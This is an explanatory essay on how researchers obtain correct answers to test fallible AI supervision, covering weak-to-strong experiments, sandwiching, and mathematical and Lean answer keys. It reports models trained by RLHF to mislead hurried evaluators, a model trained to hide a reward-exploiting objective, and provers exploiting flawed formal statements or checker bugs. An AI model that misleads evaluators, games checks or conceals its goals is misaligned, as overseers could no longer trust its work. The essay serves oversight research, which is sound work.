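# Sources of ground truth for tasks beyond a supervisor's ability to judge

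## Why a fallible supervisor needs answers from outside

Ground truth is the correct answer to a question, regardless of what anyone believes. Researchers who train or score an AI system treat a set of recorded answers, called the answer key, as ground truth. The key can contain errors, so it is worth distinguishing from ground truth.

Developers train most AI systems partly on judgements by people, and increasingly by other AI models, of whether the system's outputs are good or bad. A weak supervisor is a person or model who judges a more capable system and is sometimes wrong. Testing whether the trained system gives true answers, or only answers the supervisor would accept, requires correct answers to questions that the supervisor gets wrong.

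OpenAI made a documented error of this kind in February 2026. It ran an unreleased model on First Proof, a challenge of ten research-level mathematics problems that each required a complete proof in a specialised field. It posted attempts at all ten on 14 February, and its chief scientist said that six had a high chance of being correct, Scientific American reported at the time. Six days later, OpenAI's *Our First Proof submissions* (2026) listed five. The company had expert feedback throughout, but at first believed its attempt at problem 2 was likely correct. It changed its mind after the official commentary and further outside analysis.

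AI reviewers can also misjudge programs. *How Much Effort Does an AI Code Reviewer Need?* (2026) tested Claude models on software patches that look right but are wrong. At its high effort setting, Claude Haiku accepted 28 wrong patches, even though its reviews named the defect in 16 of them.

### Correctness and approval

A model trained on many thousands of such verdicts could learn to tell correct work from incorrect work, or to predict what the reviewer will approve.

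*Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) names these two outcomes. In its example, an AI system guards a diamond in a vault, and an added component, the reporter, answers questions about what is happening inside. Human labellers watch the camera footage and supply the training answers. A "direct translator" reports what the system has worked out about the vault. A "human simulator" gives the answer a person would reach from the footage, which is wrong whenever somebody has tampered with the camera well enough. On scenes the labellers understand, the two reporters give the same answers, so they fit the training data equally well. Once a labeller makes a mistake, the simulator fits better because it reproduces the mistake.

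Testing on the supervisor's labels does not help either. If a reviewer judges 900 of 1,000 programs correctly, a model that always gives the true verdict scores 90% against the reviewer's labels, while a model that always gives the reviewer's verdict scores 100%. Against a correct answer key, the first model scores 100% and the second 90%. The models differ only on the 100 programs where the reviewer and the key disagree (divergent items), so only those programs can show which model is more accurate. More labels from the same reviewer would only make the wrong ranking seem more certain.

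Researchers disagree about how far ordinary training pushes models towards approval. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) studied reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the standard method of training a model towards outputs that people rate highly. They gave evaluators three minutes to check a model's answer about a long text, or ten minutes to check a program, and compared the verdicts with an answer key. When the reward model was built from general chatbot preferences, training raised approval of the answers about texts by 9.4 percentage points but barely changed their correctness. The share of wrong answers that evaluators accepted rose from 46.7% to 70.2%.

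In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll examine the code and attribute much of this to serious bugs. The training set-up cut the texts so short that about 86 to 88% of examples no longer contained enough information to settle the question, so the model could hardly learn to be right. When they fixed the bugs and reran the one setting they analysed, the general reward model, training appeared to improve correctness greatly. They do not dispute the general claim that optimising for human feedback creates an incentive to mislead, but the published numbers are weak evidence for the effect, at least on the question-answering task. Both the original finding and its reversal depend on the answer key, because approval figures alone would not have distinguished a model that had become more accurate from one that had become more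 persuasive.

### The weak-to-strong experiment

In 2023 a team at OpenAI found a way to study the problem before the systems that would make it acute existed. Their motivating example is a model that writes a million lines of very complicated code, where no human could reliably say whether the code follows the user's intentions or is safe to run. Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, put a small model in the place of the human and a large one in the place of the system beyond human judgement. The procedure has three steps:

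1. Fine-tune a small pretrained model on true labels. This is the weak supervisor, and its predictions on examples it has not seen become the weak labels.
2. Fine-tune a large pretrained model on the weak labels. This is the strong student.
3. Fine-tune another copy of the large model on true labels. Its score is the ceiling, i.e. what the large model could do with a faultless supervisor.

All three then take the same test, which the experimenters score against the answer key. The performance gap recovered (PGR) is the student's gain over the supervisor, divided by the gain it would have made with true labels:

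$$\text{PGR} = \frac{\text{student} - \text{supervisor}}{\text{ceiling} - \text{supervisor}}$$

If the supervisor scores 60%, the student 72% and the ceiling 80%, the student has gained 12 of a possible 20 points, so the performance gap recovered (PGR) is 0.6. A PGR of 1 means that the errors in the weak labels did not lower the student's score. EleutherAI, a research group that repeated the experiment on openly available models, points out that a student that copied its supervisor perfectly, including its errors, would get 0. PGR is a ratio, so it doesn't show the size of the gap. The same 12-point gain would give a PGR of only 0.3 if the ceiling were 100%. PGR is also unreliable when there is hardly any gap to recover. EleutherAI set aside four of its 25 datasets because supervisor, student and ceiling all performed almost perfectly on them.

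Burns and colleagues tested models from the GPT-4 family, spanning seven orders of magnitude in pretraining compute, on three families of tasks. Plain fine-tuning on the weak labels gave uneven results.

| Task family | What the model had to do | Gap recovered | With a larger student |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language benchmarks (22 datasets) | Choose between two classes, e.g. in ethics or sentiment | Over 20% even with very weak supervisors; often over 50% for the largest students | Rises |
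| Chess puzzles | Find the best first move | Near zero with the smallest supervisors; can exceed 40% when supervisor and student are close in size | Falls |
| Reward modelling | Predict which chatbot reply people prefer | Usually about 10%; almost never over 20% | Stays poor |

An extra training term that rewards the student for confidence in its own predictions, even when they contradict the weak label, raised the median PGR on the language benchmarks from about 25% to nearly 80% for the widest gap. No method worked in all three families. The reward-modelling row needs caution because the "true" labels in that task were human preferences between replies, which are themselves a record of approval.

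The students picked up some of their supervisors' mistakes. Burns and colleagues found that a student often agreed with its supervisor at a higher rate than the supervisor was right. If a supervisor is right on 60% of items and the student agrees with it on 75%, then at least 15% of all items are shared errors. Larger students copied fewer of the errors than smaller ones did. On the language benchmarks, stopping training when accuracy against the answer key peaked added 15 percentage points of PGR over training to the end. Burns and colleagues call this cheating, since a real developer would have no key, but the gain gives some idea of how much a key helps.

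Using a much smaller pair of models, EleutherAI found that the student beat its supervisor on all 21 datasets kept for the study, so the basic effect does not depend on OpenAI's systems. The cause is less settled. *An Active-Bottleneck Mechanism for Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2026) reports that theorists have credited the student's greater capacity, stronger constraints on how it fits the labels, or stopping training before it absorbs the errors. The kind of error also matters, and *Does Weak-to-strong Generalization Happen under Spurious Correlations?* (2025) objects that existing work generally assumes clean data, although in practice both the supervisor and the examples often carry systematic biases. Accuracy is a poor guide to choosing a supervisor for a student. *Accuracy Is Not Value* (2026) treats a supervisor's value as relative to the student, and treats the clean labels needed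 to act on that value as a separate requirement.

Burns and colleagues name two differences between their set-up and the real problem, both of which probably make the results look too good. The first is imitation saliency. Future models will have learned a great deal about how people think and write, so they may easily learn to predict what a human would say. The large models in the experiment had no comparable familiarity with the mistakes of small models, so they may have been less prone to imitate them. The second difference is pretraining leakage. The large models had been trained on large amounts of human text, which very likely included simple science questions close to those in one of the benchmarks. They had in effect already seen the task done well, whereas nobody has written down examples of performance beyond the human level. As a partial answer to the leakage worry, Burns and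 colleagues used AlexNet, an older image classifier, to supervise a vision model that had never seen a classification label in pretraining. The vision model still did much better than its supervisor.

### How an answer can be known

The ceiling and the test both require true labels, and Burns and colleagues concede that there will be none for tasks humans cannot evaluate. This looks circular, because testing supervision on tasks nobody can judge requires an answer key that nobody seems able to write.

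An experiment can use a task that some people are able to judge, as long as its own supervisor cannot judge it with the time, training and tools they have, and the answer comes from somewhere else. This can happen in four ways.

Someone other than the supervisor may know the answer. People had solved the First Proof problems but never published their answers, according to The Stack's *OpenAI teases a new model capable of real mathematics research*, so the model could not have copied them from a published source. Extra time can substitute for extra expertise. For the texts that Wen and colleagues used, panels of three to five readers had set the correct answers with no time limit, while the evaluators had three minutes. Sandwiching, in which a non-expert supervises the model and a separate expert supplies the correct answers, is the best-known design of this sort. It works only for questions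 the expert can answer.

A procedure may certify the answer, as when software checks a formal proof line by line or runs a program on inputs with known correct outputs. The programming problems in Wen and colleagues came with an average of 34 tests each, while evaluators in a pilot wrote about 2.4 simple ones per program. An evaluator could therefore accept a wrong program that fails the supplied tests. The procedure certifies only what it examines, and a program can still fail on an input that no test includes.

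The answer may become known later, as it does for a forecast. Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026), in *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think*, a paper from the UK's AI Security Institute, suggest a variant that uses research projects finished after a model's training data ends, so that people know the results but the model does not. Waiting doesn't help when the outcome itself would be the harm, as when an AI system is released to find out whether it is dangerous. Griffin (2026), in *Automating alignment may be harder than automating capabilities*, calls such tasks "unsafe to verify".

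Finally, someone may have built the task from its answer. A researcher who plants a fault in a program knows where it is, however well hidden. In a 2025 auditing game, four teams of people investigated a model with a hidden objective. Its makers had trained it to exploit known biases in reward models and to conceal this. *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism* (Sheshadri, Gupta et al., 2025) has since provided a copy of the model for testing other auditing methods. The makers of such a model know the planted objective for certain, but it is much less certain whether that objective resembles one that arises by accident.

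### Crisp and fuzzy tasks

These four ways work better for some tasks than for others. Bowkis and colleagues place tasks on a spectrum from crisp to fuzzy, a distinction they take from the alignment researcher Jan Leike. A crisp task, such as proving a theorem, has clear success criteria, and experts reliably agree on the answer. A fuzzy task lacks such criteria. Some fuzzy tasks are still easy to supervise, since anyone can see whether a photograph contains a bus even if they could not write down the rule. The difficult class is hard-to-supervise fuzzy tasks, on which human judgement is also systematically flawed, so a reviewer's approval is not evidence of correctness. Their main example is deciding what a set of experiments implies about the safety of a new model. They also point out that nineteenth-century physicists widely accepted the luminiferous aether, a supposed medium for light,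 without good evidence.

Certifying procedures deal almost entirely with crisp tasks, which skews what gets measured. *Benchmarking Real Work*, a two-part series on capability evaluation, argues that benchmarks systematically undersample fuzzy tasks because tasks that are hard to grade are left out. Relying on human judgement instead brings back a milder form of the original problem. Anthropic researchers testing how well models judge research proposals concluded that human judgement had to serve as ground truth, found that people often disagreed, and concentrated on the cases where they agreed. That choice is reasonable, but it leaves out the disputed proposals, for which an answer key would be most useful.

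### Coverage, cost and representativeness

Sources of answers can be compared by their coverage, cost and representativeness. Coverage is the range of task types for which a source can supply answers. Cost is the money, expert time and waiting required for each usable answer, including the work of checking it. Representativeness is how closely the source's tasks, and the supervisor's errors on them, resemble the real oversight gap. The oversight gap is the set of tasks on which a given supervisor is unreliable, together with the way it fails on them.

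The experiment of Burns and colleagues was inexpensive because its answer keys already existed and no human had to act as supervisor. Its coverage is moderate, since it spans many subjects but almost every task is a choice between two options or a single chess move. It is not very representative, for the reasons its designers give, and above all because a small model's mistakes may not resemble those of a tired or outmatched person. This weakness matters more once PGR becomes a target. Bowkis and colleagues cite a 2026 project in which AI agents optimised for it, and they doubt that anyone can confirm that success on such a proxy carries over to the real task without some way to evaluate that task.

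## Creating and measuring the gap between supervisor and truth

Researchers who study fallible supervision usually start with a task whose answers are known and handicap the supervisor. The student must also be able to outperform the supervisor, since otherwise even perfect supervision would make no difference.

### Sandwiching

*The case for aligning narrowly superhuman models* (Cotra, 2021) proposes placing a model between two groups of people, one less capable than the model at some task and one more capable. The experts first train the model to show what it can do under good supervision. The less capable group then tries to get equally good results without the experts' help. In one example, software engineers train a model to write short functions, and people who cannot code try to match their results. In another, people who speak only one of two languages try to train a translation model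 as well as bilingual people did.

Cotra expected the weaker group to need help, such as models that explain technical terms or a way to split the problem among many people. A commenter on Cotra's post added that the second round of training should use no data from the experts, and Cotra agreed. A method that uses expert data would not work where there are no experts.

*Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (Bowman, Hyun et al., 2022) turned the proposal into a research programme. In the full version, non-experts work on the model until they are convinced it is reliable, and then experts check it. Researchers repeat this with better methods, aiming to find one that lets non-experts succeed at the first attempt without outside correction.

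Their own trial was simpler. Participants could chat with the model but not retrain it, and existing answer keys replaced live experts. One group answered questions from MMLU, a set of multiple-choice exam questions that often require specialised knowledge. The other answered questions from QuALITY, which tests understanding of short stories of about 5,000 words. Participants had five minutes, but reading such a story takes 15 to 30 minutes.

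| Who answered | MMLU | QuALITY, 5 minutes |
|---|---|---|
| People alone | 57.2% | 48.6% |
| Model alone, simple prompt | 57.2% | 59.2% |
| Model alone, best method tried | 65.6% | 66.9% |
| People with the model | 75.4% | 76.8% |
| People with the model, weighted majority vote | 78.0% | 86.0% |
| Experts or untimed readers (earlier estimates) | 90.0% | 93.5% |

People scored higher with the model's help than either they or the model did alone, so the basic design is workable. But the majority-vote scores have a sampling error of 7 or 8 points either way, because each group's five members answered 100 questions with its help. Bowman and colleagues also dropped one person from each group for doing too well unaided (84% on MMLU and 89% on QuALITY). A supervisor who rarely fails creates no gap to study, but removing such people makes it harder to notice when the model's help is useless. Participants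 also saw the correct answer after each question, which a supervisor couldn't in a real oversight gap. This seems to have taught them little, since their accuracy rose by an average of only 0.7% between the first and second halves of the work.

The confidence ratings are more worrying for oversight, because the model's help made participants more accurate without helping them identify which of their answers to doubt. When the group's combined answer carried the maximum confidence of 99%, it was right only 81% of the time on MMLU and 88% on QuALITY. Some participants accepted false claims from the model that sounded plausible and that they could not check.

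In 2026, Bowkis and colleagues restated the idea of sandwiching for fuzzy tasks. They proposed using tasks that are easy for a domain expert to supervise but hard for a non-expert, then measuring how much different oversight methods improve the non-expert's judgement. This would extend sandwiching beyond multiple-choice questions to questions such as what a set of related experiments jointly implies.

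### Ways to weaken a supervisor

Besides non-experts, the supervisors could be people who can do the task but are given too little time or denied relevant facts, as another commenter on Cotra's post suggested. A smaller model can also be the supervisor, and *A Comparative Analysis on Ethical Benchmarking in Large Language Models* (2024) counts the weak-to-strong experiment as an application of sandwiching. The choice matters because different supervisors are likely to make different kinds of mistakes.

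| Supervisor | What it lacks | Errors to expect | How an expert facing a superhuman system differs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smaller model | Capacity | Follows surface cues; erratic on borderline items | Makes human mistakes, which the student may know well from its training text |
| Non-expert | Knowledge | Accepts fluent, plausible claims; shares common misconceptions | Knows the field, and errs where the field errs |
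| Expert short of time | Thoroughness | Misses edge cases and unread passages | May still err with unlimited time |
| Judge without the source text | Evidence | Accepts invented or selective quotations | May have all the evidence and fail to understand it |

Bowkis and colleagues give several reasons why errors in AI-generated research may be harder to catch than errors in human research. One is that training on human approval leaves a system with the errors reviewers tend to miss. An experimenter can reproduce this effect with any of the four supervisors by training the student on the supervisor's verdicts, but not by showing the supervisor a fixed set of wrong answers. Another is that AI systems may make mistakes a person would be unlikely to make. Bowkis and colleagues imagine a research agent that names a file "scheming_test.py", which reveals the test's purpose to the model being tested.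 An experiment can include such mistakes only if the work under review comes from an AI system.

A very capable system may also rely on arguments that no human can follow. Non-experts are probably the closest stand-in for a supervisor in that position, because an extra hour does not replace years of training, whereas a reader given five minutes for a story needs only about twenty more. A sensible approach is to develop methods with smaller models, which can label thousands of items cheaply, and then test the most promising methods on non-experts.

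### Training against a hurried evaluator

Wen and colleagues limited the judges' time and trained the model to win approval. Their reading task again used QuALITY, reduced to two answer options per question. For this task, 35 people hired online judged the model's choice and its supporting argument. For the programming task, they recruited ten engineering and computer science students with Python experience, who could write their own tests and run the code.

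To imitate evaluators' reliance on a few simple tests, the programming task gave full reward to any program that passed the two simplest tests in the set. After training, approval rose by 14.3 percentage points while correctness hardly changed. Evaluators accepted 29.6% of the original model's wrong programs and 47.9% of the trained model's. They put at least as much effort into checking the trained model's programs, spending slightly longer on each (558 seconds against 540) and writing slightly more tests. The original model's wrong programs typically failed the first test an evaluator wrote. The trained model's could pass all three to five of an evaluator's tests, and their tangled code was harder to check by reading.

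The reading task showed the same pattern with a reward model built from people's judgements of arguments about the stories. Approval rose by 6 points, and evaluators accepted 65.1% of wrong answers, up from 41.0%. As a control, Wen and colleagues trained models directly on correctness. Those models became more accurate, and their remaining errors misled people far less often.

In the reading task, the bugs that Chandna and colleagues found cut the stories short for the model and hid them entirely from the reward model. When they fixed both bugs and used a newer model, training raised accuracy from 49% to 72%. When they kept the newer model but put the bugs back, accuracy stayed close to guessing, although reward and correctness no longer moved in opposite directions. The original result therefore seems to depend on details of the set-up. Chandna and colleagues did not repeat the human study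 or retrain the programming model. They found that about 35% of the programming prompts were cut short, but in *Do language models really learn to mislead humans via RLHF*, the forum version of their critique, they say they would be somewhat surprised if such bugs explained most of the programming effect.

In a reply included in the forum version, Wen and colleagues say that cutting texts short is common in widely used training software, and that they hid the story from the reward model to imitate a reviewer with no time to check long sources. The second point is reasonable, since a judge without the source text is a legitimate weak supervisor. Hiding most of the story from the student is harder to defend, because the experiment then cannot show whether training would have favoured approval over truth. The programming result is the stronger of the two, though it still needs independent replication.

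### Scoring the divergent items

Overall accuracy can hide the difference that such experiments are meant to find. Suppose a test has 1,000 yes/no items and a perfect answer key, and the supervisor gets 250 wrong. Two students trained on the supervisor's judgements both score 85%.

| | Correct where the supervisor is right (750 items) | Correct on divergent items (250) | Overall accuracy | Agreement with supervisor |
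|---|---|---|---|---|
| Student A | 700 (93%) | 150 (60%) | 85% | 80% |
| Student B | 750 (100%) | 100 (40%) | 85% | 90% |

The two students also have the same PGR, 0.5 with a ceiling of 95%, because PGR depends only on overall scores. But Student B repeated 150 of the supervisor's 250 mistakes, while Student A repeated 100 and made another 50 errors on the 750 items the supervisor got right. Student B would be the better choice for work that the supervisor already judges well, and Student A for work inside the oversight gap.

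Many studies publish only totals, but a reader can often work out the divergent score from them. Accuracy and agreement with the supervisor both count the items that student and supervisor get right, so any difference between the two figures comes from the divergent items. If $A$ is the student's accuracy, $G$ its agreement with the supervisor and $e$ the supervisor's error rate, all on the same yes/no items, then the student's accuracy on divergent items is

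$$d = \frac{1}{2} + \frac{A - G}{2e}$$

For Student A, the formula gives 0.5 + (0.85 − 0.80)/0.5 = 0.6. It does not work for questions with more than two options, because a student's answer can then match neither the key nor the supervisor's answer. A study that uses such questions should report the share of answers that match the key, the share that match the supervisor's, and the share that match neither.

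The calculation has to use the same items throughout. Bowman and colleagues tested people with and without the model on different sets of 100 questions, so their data cannot show how many of people's unaided mistakes the model helped them correct.

Sampling error is larger on the divergent items because there are fewer of them. For a proportion $p$ measured on $n$ items, the 95% margin is about

$$1.96\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

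With $p$ = 0.6 and $n$ = 250, the margin is about 6 points either way. Student A's true rate probably lies between 54% and 66%, and Student B's between 34% and 46%, so the difference between them is unlikely to be due to chance. If the two students' scores were statistically independent, telling 60% from 55% would take about 750 divergent items, which means a test of 3,000 items at this supervisor's error rate.

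A more accurate supervisor means the test needs more keyed items. If the supervisor were wrong on only 5% of items, 1,000 items would yield 50 divergent ones and a margin of error of nearly 14 points. Nobody can tell which items are divergent until the key exists, so finding each one would take an average of 20 keyed items instead of four.

A student may score low on divergent items because it copied its supervisor's errors or because the items are hard, since supervisors tend to fail on difficult items. Scoring the ceiling model, the copy trained on true labels, on the same 250 items helps distinguish these explanations. If the ceiling model gets 90%, the weak labels lowered Student A's score by 30 points, but if it gets 62%, they made almost no difference. The assumption that the answer key is perfect also matters more here than elsewhere, because errors in the key tend to fall among the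 divergent items.

### Random and systematic errors

Two supervisors can each mislabel 250 of 1,000 items and still provide very different tests of whether a student learns the truth or imitates its supervisor. Suppose the first supervisor's errors are random. Nothing about an item predicts an error, so the student cannot learn to reproduce the errors on new items. The best it can do is learn the true rule, which agrees with 75% of the supervisor's labels. A student that would have imitated predictable errors therefore looks truthful.

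The second supervisor approves every program that passes a simple test, and its 250 errors are programs that pass the test but fail on unusual inputs. A student that learns to apply the same test will agree with 100% of the labels, while a truthful student will agree with 75%. Training therefore favours imitating the supervisor, and a high score on the items where the labels and the truth differ means that the student judged correctly despite that incentive. An experimenter who simulates a weak supervisor by flipping a quarter of the correct labels at random tests only whether the student can tolerate noise.

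*Accuracy Is Not Value* proves a version of this point for a simple class of students whose predictions are a linear function of the labels. Such a student inherits the errors it can represent and filters out the rest. In one example, the supervisors have an average squared error of 5 in two worlds. The student's error is 3 in the first world and 6 in the second, depending only on whether the supervisors' largest error is one the student can represent. The proof does not cover retraining a whole language model, but it shows that a supervisor's error rate alone does not determine how demanding a test is.

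One check for systematic errors is to have two supervisors of the same type judge the same items. In Wen and colleagues' programming task, the evaluators' verdicts correlated at 0.49 with correctness and 0.63 with one another. If the evaluators had erred independently, their verdicts would have correlated with one another at only about 0.24 (0.49 squared). They evidently made many of the same mistakes, as one would expect from people who all write a few simple tests. A second check is to train a simple model to predict, from the item alone, where the supervisor will go wrong. If the model succeeds, a student could learn the same pattern.

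A similar problem affects methods that avoid human labels on the hard task. *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* (Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues, 2026) tests techniques that train a model without labels, or with labels only for easier tasks, in the hope that it will report what it takes to be true. The model saw pairs of solutions to maths problems, one right and one wrong, with a distracting feature added to one of them at random, regardless of which was right. In one version, the prompt said that a character agreed with that solution. Performance dropped when the feature was prominent enough. On a set of political statements, most methods picked up the speaker's political leaning even when the prompt asked about factual accuracy. Canavan and colleagues conclude that earlier tests may have been too optimistic, because they often used data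 in which no feature stood out more than truth.

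## Mathematics and games: answers a procedure can certify

Scoring divergent items requires an answer key with very few errors, and mathematics is the field most likely to supply one. Researchers use three kinds of mathematical key, listed here from weakest to strongest.

| Kind of key | What a pass establishes | What can still be wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Final answer | The submitted answer equals the recorded one | The recorded answer, and all of the reasoning |
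| Graded written proof | Particular readers found no serious error | Anything those readers missed |
| Formal proof | A formal statement follows from the permitted axioms | The translation of the question into that statement |

### Matching a final answer

A final-answer key holds a number, formula or other short result for each question, and a program compares the submitted answer with it. Scoring takes almost no effort, but a match does not certify the reasoning. Striking out the two sixes in 16/64 gives the correct answer, 1/4, even though cancelling digits is not a valid method and would wrongly reduce 13/36 to 1/6.

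This matters a lot when the supervisor's job is to judge arguments. Suppose a supervisor reads 1,000 worked solutions and decides whether each argument is sound. Of these, 300 end in a wrong answer and 700 in the right one, but 70 of the 700 contain a serious mistake. A supervisor who judges every argument correctly will reject those 70. A study that uses final answers as its key will report 93% accuracy for this supervisor, and all 70 disagreements will be errors in the key. A student that checks only the last line of each solution will score 100%.

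The recorded answers can also be wrong. FrontierMath is a set of several hundred unpublished problems that expert mathematicians wrote and vetted. A typical problem takes a specialist hours, and the hardest take days. In May 2026 the research organisation Epoch AI, which runs the set, announced on its page *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. After people reviewed the problems in full, Epoch AI released a corrected version on 12 June that addressed errors in 42% of them (*FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)*, 2026). According to the reference site systems-analysis.ru, Epoch AI corrected 135 of the original 350 problems and removed 12, which left 338. The corrections changed the wording of problems and the procedures for evaluating answers, so scores on the old and new versions are not directly comparable.

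Models scored higher on the corrected set, but their ranking stayed broadly similar, according to Backlist's *FrontierMath v2 audit fixed errors in 42% of problems*, which reposts Epoch's announcement. A faulty key can therefore still rank models fairly well, since its errors lower every model's score. It is much less useful for studying a supervisor's mistakes. Suppose a key is wrong on 100 of 300 items, and a supervisor answers 80% of the items correctly, with errors unrelated to the key's. The supervisor will be right and the key wrong on about 80 items, the supervisor wrong and the key right on about 40, and both wrong on about 20. At most about 140 of the supervisor's answers will be marked wrong, and about 80 of those will be correct.

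Some questions need no recorded answer because a program can test any proposed solution. A graph, for example, can be hard to find but easy to check. Adamczewski and Bloom's *FrontierMath Erdős* describes two sets of such unsolved problems. HorizonMath accepts a formula if it matches a numerical value to high precision, which is strong evidence but not proof. Epoch's set, FrontierMath: Open Problems, lost two problems in July 2026 because their checking programs could not reliably recognise correct solutions. Epoch also estimates that 10 to 40% of that set is unsolvable because the required objects do not exist. Most open problems do not fit this format because they require a proof of a general statement.

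### Grading a written proof

A grader who reads the whole argument can reject a correct answer reached by bad reasoning. A high grade means that those particular graders found no serious error with the time and knowledge they had.

The second round of First Proof shows the work involved. The organisers ran four AI systems on ten problems, and thirty expert referees reviewed the 39 submissions, two or three to each, without knowing who or what had written them. Seven of the ten problems received at least one passing grade. The referees also assessed novelty, exposition and citations, and they could ask for revisions instead of rejecting a flawed proof. These practices make sense for a journal, but they make the grades less suitable as an answer key because a grade can drop for reasons unrelated to correctness. Researchers who want to use such grades should have the referees record correctness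 separately.

A proof's grade in effect records a stronger supervisor's approval, so using graded proofs as a key is a form of sandwiching, with referees as the experts. As in other sandwiching, the experts can be misled, and the key then marks a flawed proof as correct. OpenAI's misjudged attempt at problem 2 in the first round suggests that this is a practical risk. Referees must also grade every new system's proofs, whereas a final-answer key can be reused.

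### Checking a formal proof

A formal proof is written in a language precise enough for a computer to check every step. In Lean, the most common system for this in AI research, a component called the kernel does the checking. According to Ammanamanchi, Bhat and Biderman (2026) in *Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking*, the kernel certifies that a given proof establishes a given formal statement. The kernel does not check whether the formal statement means the same as the original question.

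Take the false claim that subtracting 1 from a whole number that is zero or more never gives a negative result. It fails for 0, because 0 − 1 = −1. Someone might translate it into Lean like this:

```
theorem never_negative (n : ℕ) : 0 ≤ n - 1 := Nat.zero_le _
```

Lean accepts the proof because it defines subtraction on ℕ (the natural numbers 0, 1, 2 and so on) so that any result below zero becomes zero. The theorem is true for that operation, but it isn't the claim anyone meant to test. The statement would be false for integers, so it would have no proof.

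Leaving out a condition can have the opposite effect. *The Faithfulness Gap* (2026) gives the example of the standard theorem that a continuous function on a compact set (roughly, a closed and bounded one) attains its maximum. The formal version must add that the set is not empty, which mathematicians rarely mention. Without this condition, the formal statement is false, and a perfect solver would fail the item. In a pilot on graduate-level analysis, 19% of one AI translator's statements differed in meaning from the originals.

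Contradictory assumptions are worse, because anything follows from them. One item in an earlier version of CombiBench, a set of combinatorics problems, assumed that a sequence had no shorter period, but stated this in a way that no sequence could satisfy. A solver could therefore prove the conclusion without doing any combinatorics. *Beyond Correctness* (2026) reports an even simpler failure, in which all five outputs from the first run of its translation system were empty files. They passed because the only test was whether Lean reported an error.

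Ammanamanchi and colleagues looked for such faults in five widely used benchmarks. Their programs found 398 defects that a machine could confirm across 13 released versions, which contain about 10,000 problems. Problems that appear in several versions are counted once for each. The defects can lower or raise scores. Two AI provers solved none of 20 unprovable statements, but after the statements were corrected, one solved three and the other solved two. Correcting other statements that the translation had made too easy lowered the provers' scores.

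The best-known recent case is Erdős problem 124, posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős. In late 2025 Aristotle, an AI prover made by the company Harmonic, produced a formal proof. According to Ammanamanchi and colleagues, Aristotle had exploited a weaker version of the problem than Erdős intended, and nobody noticed the faulty translation until the trivial proof appeared. *Formal Conjectures* (2026), which describes the Google DeepMind library that supplied the statement, reports however that the statement contained an unintended extra assumption but that Aristotle's proof did not use it. If that was the only fault, it did no harm, since a proof that doesn't use an assumption also works without it. In problem 480, the translator required the variable *m* to be non-zero when the condition should have applied to *n*.

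The original wording may also be unclear. *Resolution of Erdős Problem #728* (2026) describes an early AI solution that settled one version of the problem, though it was not obvious whether Erdős had meant that version. The Formal Conjectures library now holds 7,559 statements, and its maintainers have corrected 291 faulty ones. They use human review and also run automated provers on the statements. Most of the resulting proofs and disproofs reveal a mistake in the translation.

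The checking software needs protection too. A bug in Lean versions before 4.20.0 let some proofs through without the kernel's normal checks, and at least three proofs claimed for the DeepSeek-Prover-V2 model depended on it. Comparator, a checker from the organisation that develops Lean, is designed for solvers that may cheat. It compiles the submission in isolation, requires the theorem to match a trusted copy exactly, allows only Lean's three standard axioms, and passes the whole proof through the kernel again. With these checks in place, the main remaining weakness is the translation of the question into Lean.

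### A true theorem with a doubtful argument

A formal proof can be a poor answer key for judging a written argument, even when its formal statement faithfully captures the problem. In September 2026 OpenAI announced a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, which asks whether the equations of fluid motion always have well-behaved solutions, and published a paper with a Lean proof. OpenAI took the formal statement from Formal Conjectures with only technical changes, so it had not chosen a convenient version of the question.

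Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), in *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*, found that the Lean proof does not follow the paper. In one lemma, the paper claims a bound that requires four more derivatives of the input than of the output. The closest Lean theorem requires five, so it is weaker, and its proof uses a different infinite series. Elsewhere, the Lean code proves a different bound by a substantially different argument. Bastounis and colleagues claim that the Lean proof does not guarantee that the paper is right, but they do not claim that the paper is wrong. According to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up*, Hansen believes that the code does reflect a solution, and OpenAI says its models may have found two distinct proofs.

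An example from the same study shows how this can happen. A written proof of the true claim that $x^3 - x^2 - x + 1 \ge 0$ whenever $x \ge -1$ wrongly factors the polynomial as $(x-1)(x+1)^2$. At $x = 0$ that product is −1, while the polynomial equals 1. Bastounis and colleagues asked GPT-6 Astra, an OpenAI model, to write this argument in Lean, and it returned a valid proof based on the correct factors, $(x-1)^2(x+1)$. Anyone who assumed that the written argument was correct because Lean accepted this proof would have recorded a wrong proof as correct.

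Translation seems to fail most often on incorrect steps, which are the ones a key needs to catch. *LeanSide* (2026) describes a tool that translates students' proofs into Lean. Experts judged that it had misrepresented 18 of 1,038 correct steps but 22 of 117 incorrect ones. In 12 cases, the student's small error prevented the code from compiling, and the software automatically fixed it. A supervisor who then caught the student's error would be wrong according to the key.

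A formal proof is therefore an excellent answer key for whether a statement is true, but a poor one for whether an informal argument for it is sound, unless someone who understands both versions compares them step by step. The supervisor could instead judge the formal proof itself, but few of the people whose judgement matters can read it.

### Problems whose answer nobody knew

Since Lean needs no recorded answer, it can certify results that no human knew beforehand. Epoch AI used this in FrontierMath Erdős, released in September 2026. The set contains 68 conjectures that Erdős posed or popularised and that were still open in August. Thomas Bloom, who runs a website that catalogues Erdős's problems, chose them from 652 open ones for their interest and difficulty. An AI system must prove either the conjecture or its negation in Lean, and Comparator checks the result. A false conjecture is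 therefore still a fair problem, although in principle there may be no proof either way.

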